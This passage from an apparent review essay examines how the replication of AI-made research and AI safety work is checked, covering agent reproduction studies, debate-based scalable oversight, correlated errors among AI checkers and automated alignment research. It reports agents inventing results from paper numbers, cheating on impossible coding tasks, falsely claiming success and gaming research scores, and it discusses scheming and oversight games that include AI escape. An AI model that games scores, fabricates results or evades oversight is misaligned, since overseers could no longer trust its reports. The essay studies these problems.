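| Reanalyse the same data, with at least five analysts per paper | 100 | 34% of analyses gave nearly the same size of effect, 74% the same conclusion |
| Repeat the study on new data | 164 | 49% replicated |

Reruns often failed for mundane reasons such as missing data. Only 24% of a sample of 600 papers had data available. When authors had shared both data and code, 77% of results matched precisely, compared with 11% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

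Tyner and colleagues mainly counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction, but they also tried 12 other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported, so bad luck can't explain many of the failures if the original effect sizes were right. Those sizes were probably too large. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, which means that the typical effect explained about 1% of the variation in outcomes instead of 6%. Some of the failed replications may therefore have missed real effects that were too small for them to detect, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of social science is false.

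Botched repeats are a more direct concern in biomedical experiments. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a group of more than 50 laboratories, reported in 2025 on its attempts to repeat experiments from Brazilian papers. An independent committee accepted only 97 of 143 repeats as valid. These covered 47 experiments, of which 15% to 45% replicated, depending on the criterion. Such a committee is a sensible answer to the experimenter's regress if it judges how each laboratory did the work without regard to the outcome, but it needs people who know the techniques.

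Predicting which findings will replicate would save much of this effort. In SCORE, groups of people predicted the outcome correctly in 76% to 78% of cases using the best measures. SCORE also tested three automated systems, and none was consistently effective. The systems came from a project that began in 2019, so their results are weak evidence about current AI models.

### AI agents that rerun and reanalyse studies

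The best comparison of people and AI at replication is a randomised trial, but it used models from 2024. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to rerun a published social science study, look for coding errors and propose further tests. Some teams could not use AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. Members of "AI-led" teams could not read the paper, code or data directly and had to work through ChatGPT.

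| Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The figures for AI-led teams are out of date, as Brodeur and colleagues expected when they called them a lower bound. More worryingly, AI-assisted teams reran the studies about as well as human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect a paper's claims). A successful rerun may have made them less inclined to look for mistakes, but the trial wasn't designed to test this.

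Newer agents can do most reruns alone. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code got 93.4% of individual results right and reproduced every tested result in 78% of the papers. The figures for Codex were 62.1% and 35.8%. People had already reproduced nearly all of the tasks, so these figures measure the agents' skill rather than the quality of the papers.

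Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. The correct answer was to report this, and both agents always did when they had only the available data and code. When the researchers also supplied the published paper, Claude Code's score on these tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%. When they also asked for the analysis that best matched the paper, Claude Code scored 70% and Codex 60%. The agents had invented results using numbers from the paper. An honest researcher might easily give a similar instruction, such as asking an agent to "make sure" that a study reproduces.

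Hiding a paper's results from agents keeps them from copying those results. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents each paper's data, a description of its methods, and its tables with the numbers removed. The agents had to write the analysis from scratch, so they could not inherit a bug from the original code. Across 48 papers, the three best agents found an effect in the same direction as the original 85% to 91% of the time. Most errors came from incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers, so this kind of check is also useful for finding those gaps.

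Agents seem less independent when they reanalyse data in their own way. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse 180 studies from SCORE. It produced usable estimates for 169 and agreed with the original conclusion in 80% of those. In the 82 studies where they could compare it with human analysts, the model agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of cases and the analysts in 83%.

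That result favors the model only if the original papers were right. The model's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published effects but at only 0.11 with the human analysts' estimates. Holtdirk and colleagues warn that the model may have followed the original paper's analysis more closely, while people explored other reasonable approaches. If so, the model's agreement with a paper is weaker evidence that the finding is robust.

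Agents have more trouble when a study needs new data. Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026), in *ReplicatorBench*, tested them on 39 claims that people had already tried to replicate, about half successfully. GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team on 30 of the claims, whereas always guessing "replicated" would have been right on 20. It ran the analyses well, but when it had to search the web for new data, it found everything it needed for only 3 of 19 studies. The researchers supplied the data for the later stages. The models are now old, and better ones will probably search better, but they still won't be able to find data that nobody has collected.

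Agents may also appear more reliable than they are when they set their own targets. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026), an agent turned each paper's claims into a list of targets and then tried to match them. According to a summary, *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agent matched all 158 targets in 12 runs on four papers. But different runs divided the same paper into different targets, and some runs came closer to the published numbers than others.

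### How AI-made findings fare when experts check them

AI systems also produce their own findings. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers and running about 42,000 lines of code. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The scientists redid analyses or searched the literature without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had relied on.

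Evaluators judged 79.4% of Kosmos's statements accurate, including 85.5% of those based on data analysis, 82.1% of those about the literature and 57.9% of interpretations that combined the two. These percentages fit 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements, respectively. With only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy rate for interpretations could plausibly be from 36% to 77%, so the evidence that Kosmos interprets results less accurately than it analyses data is suggestive but not strong.

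Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and closely matched a human team's unpublished results, including the conclusion that the brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then tried to rule out that the brains were also making new nucleotides. But the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and showing how fast the brain makes something requires measurements over time. Redoing the calculation would not have revealed this mistake, which lay in what Kosmos inferred from the data.

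Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, checked three hypotheses from Kosmos about how cells respond to radiation. They compared each proposed pattern with patterns from randomly chosen genes, since a group of genes that predicts no better than a random group explains nothing. One hypothesis was well supported, one was plausible but uncertain, and one was false. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but the method is good, and a statistician could apply it without knowing much about radiation.

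Most of these checks used existing data, but laboratory tests can produce new data. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposed that ripasudil, an existing eye drug, might treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) describes how people carried out the experiments that Robin suggested and Robin analysed the results. Tests on human cells supported the idea, but only a clinical trial can show whether the drug helps patients to see.

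### The cost of confirming a finding

Mitchener and colleagues estimate that an expert needs about two hours to do a data analysis like those Kosmos performs and 15 minutes to read a paper. At that rate, checking the 83 statements about data and literature in their sample would take about 117 hours, or nearly three working weeks. A single Kosmos run takes at most 12 hours and typically makes 75 to 100 claims. If a fifth of them are wrong, a reader who checks none will accept 15 to 20 false ones.

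AI should make reruns and reanalyses much cheaper. Brodeur and colleagues cite costs of about $365 to $750 for people to reproduce an economics paper. Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* that an AI assistant cut the effort of reproducing three computational studies by a factor of four to six, although people still had to guide it where the order of the analysis was unclear. Collecting new data is harder to speed up. Repeating a study that followed patients for five years takes another five years, even if an AI system found the original pattern quickly.

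Replication adds little work when a machine can rerun the original experiment. In the earlier example, where 1% of hypotheses were true, 10,000 tests produced 575 positive findings. Repeating those 575 tests would add less than 6% to the number of tests and raise the share of true findings from 14% to 72%. Repeating the tests for the 89 findings that were positive again would raise it to about 98%. The serious shortage of checking capacity therefore arises when AI finds patterns in old data and confirming them requires new patients, animals or years of observation.

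Automated laboratories could supply many of the cheaper repeats. Robots can work through the night, and a method written as machine instructions depends less on the skill of whoever repeats it. But a company or university that owns a robot laboratory may prefer to use it for new discoveries. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) notes that replication benefits everybody while the burden falls on the person who does it, who may also struggle to publish the result.

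A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, shows why running more experiments isn't enough. Software chose recipes for new inorganic materials, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from X-ray measurements. In 2023 the laboratory reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the measurements argued in 2024 that it had discovered no new materials, and that about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably disordered versions of known compounds, which the automated analysis failed to recognise. In January 2026 a correction reduced the count to 36 of 57, or 63%, according to *自律的科学発見の時代* (2026), a Japanese guide to autonomous research.

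A-Lab could have remade every powder within three weeks, but its software would probably have misread the X-ray patterns in the same way. Repeating the work in another laboratory, with a different measuring technique and different people interpreting the results, would have taken longer but provided much better evidence.

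## Scalable oversight: weaker judges and stronger systems

The chemists who re-examined A-Lab's measurements could correct its software because they had knowledge of crystals that it lacked. As AI systems improve, people will more often have to judge work that they could not have done themselves. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to make this possible. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes the problem as rewarding the right behaviour even when people can't judge it efficiently.

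"Rewarding" refers to how developers train AI systems. A system produces an answer, a judge scores it, and the developer adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. A judge who gives high scores to convincing but faulty proofs will therefore get more of them. The same methods can help someone check a finished result.

### Splitting a task into parts

A judge who can't assess a whole task may be able to assess its parts. Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, until it had one summary of the whole book. At each stage people compared a summary only with the text it was based on, so they could train the model without reading the book. About 5% of the final summaries were as good as human ones. The model is now out of date,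 but the method is still the simplest form of scalable oversight.

Its main weakness is that small mistakes add up. If a proof has 100 parts and the judge has a 99% chance of assessing each one correctly, the chance of getting all of them right is only 37%. The judge also has to assess every part, so a proof ten times as long takes ten times as much work. Some faults are also in how the parts fit together. When Kosmos drew the wrong conclusion about nucleotides in cooled mouse brains, its calculations and data were both sound, and a judge who checked each separately would have approved them.

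### Critics that look for flaws

The judge can ask another AI system, a critic, to look for mistakes instead of reading everything. It is hard to tell whether a 500-line program is correct, but if the critic reports that the program returns 7 for a certain input when it should return 8, the judge can confirm the fault by running that input. If the critic finds nothing, that doesn't prove the program is correct, because the critic may have missed a mistake.

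OpenAI found in 2024 that AI critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that did not exist. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps a weaker judge. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles whose answers a computer could mark. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct, with or without hearing from a critic. The judge was sometimes much weaker. Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5%.

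Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each made up of a critic and a judge. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers, which is valuable in training because approving a flawed answer reinforces flawed reasoning. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

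Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but their explanation is plausible and easy to test before anyone relies on a critic. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and that letting the two sides answer each other added nothing. They leave open whether any of these findings hold for fuzzy tasks, which have no agreed mechanical test and which people must judge for themselves.

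### A debate about one lemma

Debate goes further than criticism because two systems keep arguing until they reach a point small enough for the judge to settle. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Suppose the judge knows only school mathematics. One system, the defender, has written a 300-page proof, and another, the challenger, says it is wrong.

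1. The defender divides the proof into ten chapters and states what each one establishes. The challenger disputes chapter 6.
2. The defender lists the ten lemmas, or intermediate results, in chapter 6. The challenger disputes Lemma 6.4, which claims that a certain total error shrinks to zero as a number N grows.
3. The defender explains that the total is a sum of N terms, none of them larger than 1/N. The challenger replies that N terms of exactly 1/N always add up to 1. The judge tries this and finds that ten terms of 0.1 make 1, and so do a thousand terms of 0.001.
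4. The defender answers that Lemma 2.3 gives a better limit of 1/N² for each term, which would keep the total below 1/N. The challenger says that Lemma 2.3 proves only the limit of 1/N. The judge looks up Lemma 2.3, sees that the challenger is right, and rules against the proof.

The judge has read about twenty short claims, one argument and one lemma. A proof ten times as long would need only one more round. The ruling shows that the proof has a gap, but the theorem may still be true and Lemma 6.4 may be fixable.

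A ruling for the defender is weaker evidence than a ruling for the challenger, because debate exposes a mistake only if the challenger finds it. If the challenger had overlooked the error in Lemma 6.4 and attacked a sound step, the judge would have accepted a faulty proof.

### What debate theory proves

A judge limited to polynomial time can confirm a "yes" answer to any problem in NP if it is given a certificate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a debate between perfect players lets the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes problems with no known short certificates, such as confirming that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution.

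The theorem assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power, that they really are opponents, and that the judge answers the small questions correctly. The first assumption is the most problematic. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains why with an example about prime numbers.

The defender might claim that 8051 is prime because it has no factors from 2 to 29, none from 30 to 59 and none from 60 to 89. The challenger can dispute the last range and name 83. But if the number has hundreds of digits, a quick test can show that it has factors without revealing them, and finding them may be practically impossible. Both systems then know that one of the defender's claims is false, but neither knows which. If the challenger picks a range at random, it will probably pick one where the defender is right, and lose. In an obfuscated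 argument like this one, the dishonest side splits an easy question into parts so hard that an honest opponent can't find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the challenger's task. The defender, now called the "prover", still splits its claim into parts, but the challenger, now called the "estimator", only states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then chooses a part and says whether that probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. A human judgement decides the last round, and the prover gains points only if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error.

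Suppose a false claim rests on ten parts, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true but rejects the whole claim, because it holds that exactly one part is false. The prover then picks a part and challenges the 90% as too low. It gains 0.1 if the part is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if the part is false. On average the prover gains nothing, so hiding the flaw no longer benefits it.

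Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold off a dishonest prover in this way with effort "comparable" to the prover's. But their bound on the effort includes the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is useful mainly when the prover splits each claim into very few parts.

They also prove that an honest prover can win if it knows the answer to every part and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of error whenever each part has at most an ε chance of error. Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. Here ρ is 4, so if each study's verdict has a 1% chance of error, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of error.

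A mathematical proof is less stable, because one bad step ruins it. If it has ten steps, each with a 1% chance of error, the chance that the proof fails can be as high as 10%, so ρ is 10. Prover–estimator debate saves effort when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts, which is never true of a plain chain of steps. It therefore suits a review of medical evidence better than the 300-page proof. When an argument is unstable, the protocol tends to reject it, even if it is correct.

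The original version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition. Nobody yet knows how often AI systems would use obfuscated arguments in practice, and AISI still wants researchers to build a set of test questions for such arguments.

### How well judges do

Theorems about perfect debaters don't show how real judges behave. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people and several AI models as judges. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technical developments. Each judge chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some judges instead questioned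 a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, after talking to one adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people using weighted votes, after a debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85% | 79% |

People started below 50% partly because the experiment was designed so that about half of them held a mistaken view of the general topic. Debate clearly improved their answers. The percentages fit 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it. With so few people, the true accuracy after a debate could be from about 47% to 68%. The result for individual judges is therefore good evidence that debate works better than listening to one adviser, but weak evidence that it works better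 than guessing. The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy may have been due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but not by a statistically significant amount. People may have learned which side won the argument without learning much about the subject.

These experiments compare a few fixed pairs of judges and debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight changes as the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees widens. They measured the gap in Elo points, the chess rating scale on which a player 400 points ahead should win about 91% of the time. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist a more capable opponent, then fitted lines to the results.

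| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate's large lead over the other methods is misleading because guessing would succeed half the time. The figures already assume that the overseer can use intermediate models, each checking one slightly stronger than itself. Every check has to succeed, so three independent checks that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed only 73% of the time.

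Encouragingly, Engels and colleagues found that in debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If that continues, improving the judge will help oversight more than an equal improvement in the debaters will hurt it. The models were from 2025 or earlier and were following instructions to deceive, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The general pattern, that oversight gets harder as the capability gap grows, is more likely to last.

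Training models through debate could help or hurt oversight. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments that tried it. In one, the models became less prone to gaming their reward than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. In the other, they became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### AI reviewers and the 940-page draft

AI systems were poor at finding errors in research papers as recently as 2025. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Son and colleagues gave models 83 published papers containing 91 known errors, each of which had led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them, and only about 6% of the problems it reported were among the known errors.

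By November 2026 AI reviewers could find problems in research-level mathematics that very few people were qualified to read. One example is Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempt to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, begun 12 years earlier. Ravi Vakil posted the draft on the day that Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof written with Claude. According to *AI六周，人类十二年* (Dawan News, 2026), it covered an even wider family of functions than Claude's proof did. *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) described the work as "all human, with no AI". The number theorist Brian Conrad had read it closely for months and given extensive feedback, and it was looking good so far. Masullo was to spend a year at Stanford polishing it, but Vakil released it early and asked people to check it quickly.

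According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of "different AI models".

The evidence doesn't establish that AI did in eight hours what an expert had failed to do in months. Masullo and Conrad already knew that the draft had scattered gaps, and some of the reports may have described the same ones. Conrad was also helping to improve the argument, not looking for a reason to reject it. And the comparison is between one reader and an unknown number of people, each with an AI model. Nobody can say how accurate the AI reviewers were without knowing how many reports were false alarms.

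Even so, the case is strong evidence that AI can add to checking capacity. Few people can read 940 pages of new number theory, and hardly any could do so in a day. The criticism also worked as it should, because each report pointed to a place in the proof, and Masullo and Conrad knew the argument well enough to judge whether the complaint was right. Readers would have learned much less if the AI models had found nothing in eight hours, since that would not have shown that the proof was correct. This is why Vakil also hoped that somebody would formalise it.

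### Why two checkers can miss the same error

The most serious objection to AI checkers is that they may miss the same errors. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of the errors in a set of papers. Together they will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, only if the errors that one misses are no harder than usual for the other to catch.

Both checkers might always miss the same 80 errors, perhaps because they learned the same mistaken fact. If each also misses 20 of the other 920 at random, each still misses 100 in total, or 10%. Together they miss the 80 shared errors, plus 20 × 20 ÷ 920 of the rest, which is less than one. The pair therefore misses about 8% of the errors, eight times the result of the simple calculation. Ten such checkers would still miss 8%, even though their unanimous approval would look very convincing.

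Two checkers with no common origin can still miss the same errors more often than chance predicts, because some errors are harder to see than others. If both catch the obvious half of the errors and each misses 20% of the harder half, each misses 10% overall. Both miss 20% of 20% of the harder half, which is 2% of all errors. That is double the 1% they would both miss if all errors were equally hard to see.

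AI models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common. Worryingly, the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

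The 60% figure can't be used directly in the calculation above, because it measures whether models give the same wrong answer, not whether they overlook the same flaw in a proof. Carro and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They had panels of three to seven AI judges vote or deliberate, and no arrangement significantly improved accuracy, even as the panels grew. When one judge disagreed with the rest of a panel of identical models, it abandoned a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one.

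Copies of one model also tend to think of the same things. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), copies of Claude working on the same research problem quickly settled on similar ideas unless each had a different starting point. If they had been looking for mistakes, they would probably have looked in similar places.

Human checkers may share the blind spots too. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training an AI system to win people's approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. The paper is about AI-made safety research and does not measure this effect. But the argument applies wherever human approval shapes the training, and it implies that a person may miss more mistakes in an AI system's work than in a colleague's.

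### Diverse models, independent evidence and spot checks

An obvious remedy is to use models that differ from one another, and there is some evidence for it. In Carro and colleagues' mixed panels, correct minorities became the more persuasive ones, reversing the pattern among lone judges. The people who found problems in Masullo's draft also used several models. But Kim, Garg and colleagues' results suggest that using models from different companies may not be enough, because good models increasingly make the same mistakes.

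Which errors a checker misses matters more than how many it misses. In the example with 80 shared errors, a third checker of the same kind would catch none of them. A much worse checker that misses half of all errors, but independently of the others, would cut the number to about 40. A mediocre reviewer with an unusual background can therefore be more useful than another excellent model.

The most reliable way to make checks independent is to use different kinds of evidence. Running a program, looking for a counterexample, repeating an experiment with another instrument and checking a proof in Lean can all go wrong, but seldom in the same way as a reader. A hundred AI reviewers finding a proof convincing is weaker evidence than one formal proof of the right statement. But this approach works best for results that already have good tests. For a fuzzy task, such as judging whether an experiment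 supports a broad theory, there may be no test to run. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate and similar methods lack a good way to combine many pieces of evidence that share assumptions.

People can also use spot checks to estimate how many errors the AI checkers miss. If experts examine 50 randomly chosen results that the AI checkers have passed and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the passed results are wrong. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, they would have to examine about 300 and find no errors. First Proof's referees needed about a day and a half of labour for each solution, and at that rate 300 results would take one person about two years. That is a lot of work to check a single batch of results, but a reasonable amount to test a checker that will go on to read millions of pages.

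Spot checks count only the errors that experts notice. If experts notice half of them, the true rate could be twice their estimate. Researchers can measure how many errors experts miss by planting some, as Schroter and colleagues did when they tested the BMJ's reviewers. If they planted 200 errors and gave the papers to an AI checker and a human expert, they could count how many each missed and how many both missed. If each missed 20 errors but only two were the same, their mistakes would be close to independent. If 15 were the same, the second checker would add very little. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so the test would probably overstate how well both checkers do, but it would still show whether their mistakes overlap.

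## Checking AI-made research on AI safety

People can plant an error as a test only if they know what a correct result would look like. In alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, they often don't know this. For example, researchers may want to know whether a powerful new system is "scheming", meaning that it secretly and strategically pursues a goal of its own. The most direct test would be to give the system real power and watch what it does, but that could be disastrous if the system is scheming.

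*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, contrasts this with research on making AI more useful. A company can train an AI system to trade with pretend money, then with real money, and then to raise the value of a whole business. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more risk, but the company can usually survive a failure and try again. Alignment researchers can't release a dangerous superintelligence and fix the design after a catastrophe, so they have to rely on safer substitutes, such as tests of honesty and experiments on weaker systems.

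Medical researchers face a similar problem with dangerous drugs, and they handle it by testing first on cells and animals, and in small doses. Whether alignment researchers can do the same depends on how far lessons from weak systems hold for much stronger ones. According to the note, this is one of the main points of disagreement.

### The argument that hidden errors will survive

Bowkis and colleagues, who also work at the institute, examine a popular plan for making superintelligence safe. AI agents would do more and more of the alignment research, with each generation helping to show that the next is safe, until people hand over most of the work. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not scheming, and argue that the plan could still persuade people to trust a dangerous system:

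1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming.
2. Producing this assessment involves fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a system with real power.
3. The research will therefore contain mistakes that nobody notices, whether people or agents do it.
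4. Agents' mistakes will be harder to notice than people's.
5. In most sciences later work exposes such mistakes, but here people might deploy a dangerous system first.

They conclude that agents must do these tasks reliably the first time, and that nobody yet knows how to train them to.

History supports the second premise. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. They were wrong for decades without terrible consequences.

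The fourth premise is less certain, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for it besides the effect of training on human approval. Agents may make mistakes that no colleague would make, so reviewers may not look for them. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal its purpose to the system taking it. Agents may also use concepts that people can't follow, and produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

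These reasons are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29%. The tests show that agents produce misleading work, but researchers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Some strange mistakes may be easier to spot than ordinary ones. To test the premise, somebody would have to compare how often reviewers miss errors in human and AI research of similar difficulty.

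### How ten sound papers can mislead

A safety assessment can also be wrong even if every paper it relies on is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers initially think there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that an honest system always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming system has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. When the system passes them all, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000.

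Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass every test. A scheming system's chance of passing all ten tests is then a little over 10%, and the probability that a system with ten passes is scheming is about 1 in 40. Treating the tests as independent understated this probability a hundredfold, although all ten papers reported their results correctly. Another thousand tests based on the same theory would barely change it.

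Researchers who know about the shared theory can allow for it, as in this calculation. Some engineers already propose networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on one another. But an assumption that nobody has noticed won't appear in such a network. Asking an agent to pick out a few decisive papers would simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust its choice.

### Experiments with a score to improve

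Anthropic has tried automating alignment research on problems where a score can show whether a method works. In the first experiment, published in April 2026, a strong model learned from a weaker one, as a stand-in for AI systems that learn from less capable people. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it could. For example, if the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model gets 75% when it could have reached 80%, the score is 0.75.

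Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method, developed on chat tasks, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while their second-best made coding performance worse. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system and found no statistically significant improvement, though it tested only that method and used a simple way of scoring it.

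The agents also tried to game the score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, which required examining how the agents had earned their scores.

A second experiment came closer to practical safety work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes how agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults in small AI models, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed 1,601 training methods, each taking about 30 minutes to run. The score for each fault combined three to five public tests and was zero if a method failed to improve on any of them, so the agents could not succeed by specialising in a single test.

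For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers tackled. But the researchers could not see their results and revise their ideas. The AI figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably included some luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

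The safeguards had gaps too. Methods were supposed to preserve the models' general abilities, but scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed anyway because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents rerunning a method to get a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed these cases and may have missed some because it was judging copies of itself.

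Even so, the measurable target made checking far easier. The tests ranked the 1,601 methods, so nobody had to assess them all. Before using a test, people inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to see whether it measured the right thing. This resembles formal proof, where people check the statement and leave the proof to the kernel.

Chen and colleagues offer this as a partial answer to Bowkis and colleagues, since an objective test determines whether a fix works, rather than a fallible person. This is a good answer for faults that researchers can already measure. But somebody still has to judge whether a better score on a deception test means that a future, more capable system will be honest, which is the kind of fuzzy task that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks, and that agents have no measurable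 goal when a fault has no test.

They also tested a more realistic case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent had been optimizing for that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence than success on an unseen test would be.

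### Judging the work and judging its source

People who can't judge a piece of research directly may still be able to judge where it came from. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls the direct approach "output-focused" evaluation and the indirect one "process-focused" evaluation. A physicist can evaluate a string theory textbook by working through its claims, while other readers can consider the authors' reputation and how other experts reviewed the book.

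Most judgements rely on both the output itself and assumptions about whoever produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is also assuming that Bob couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

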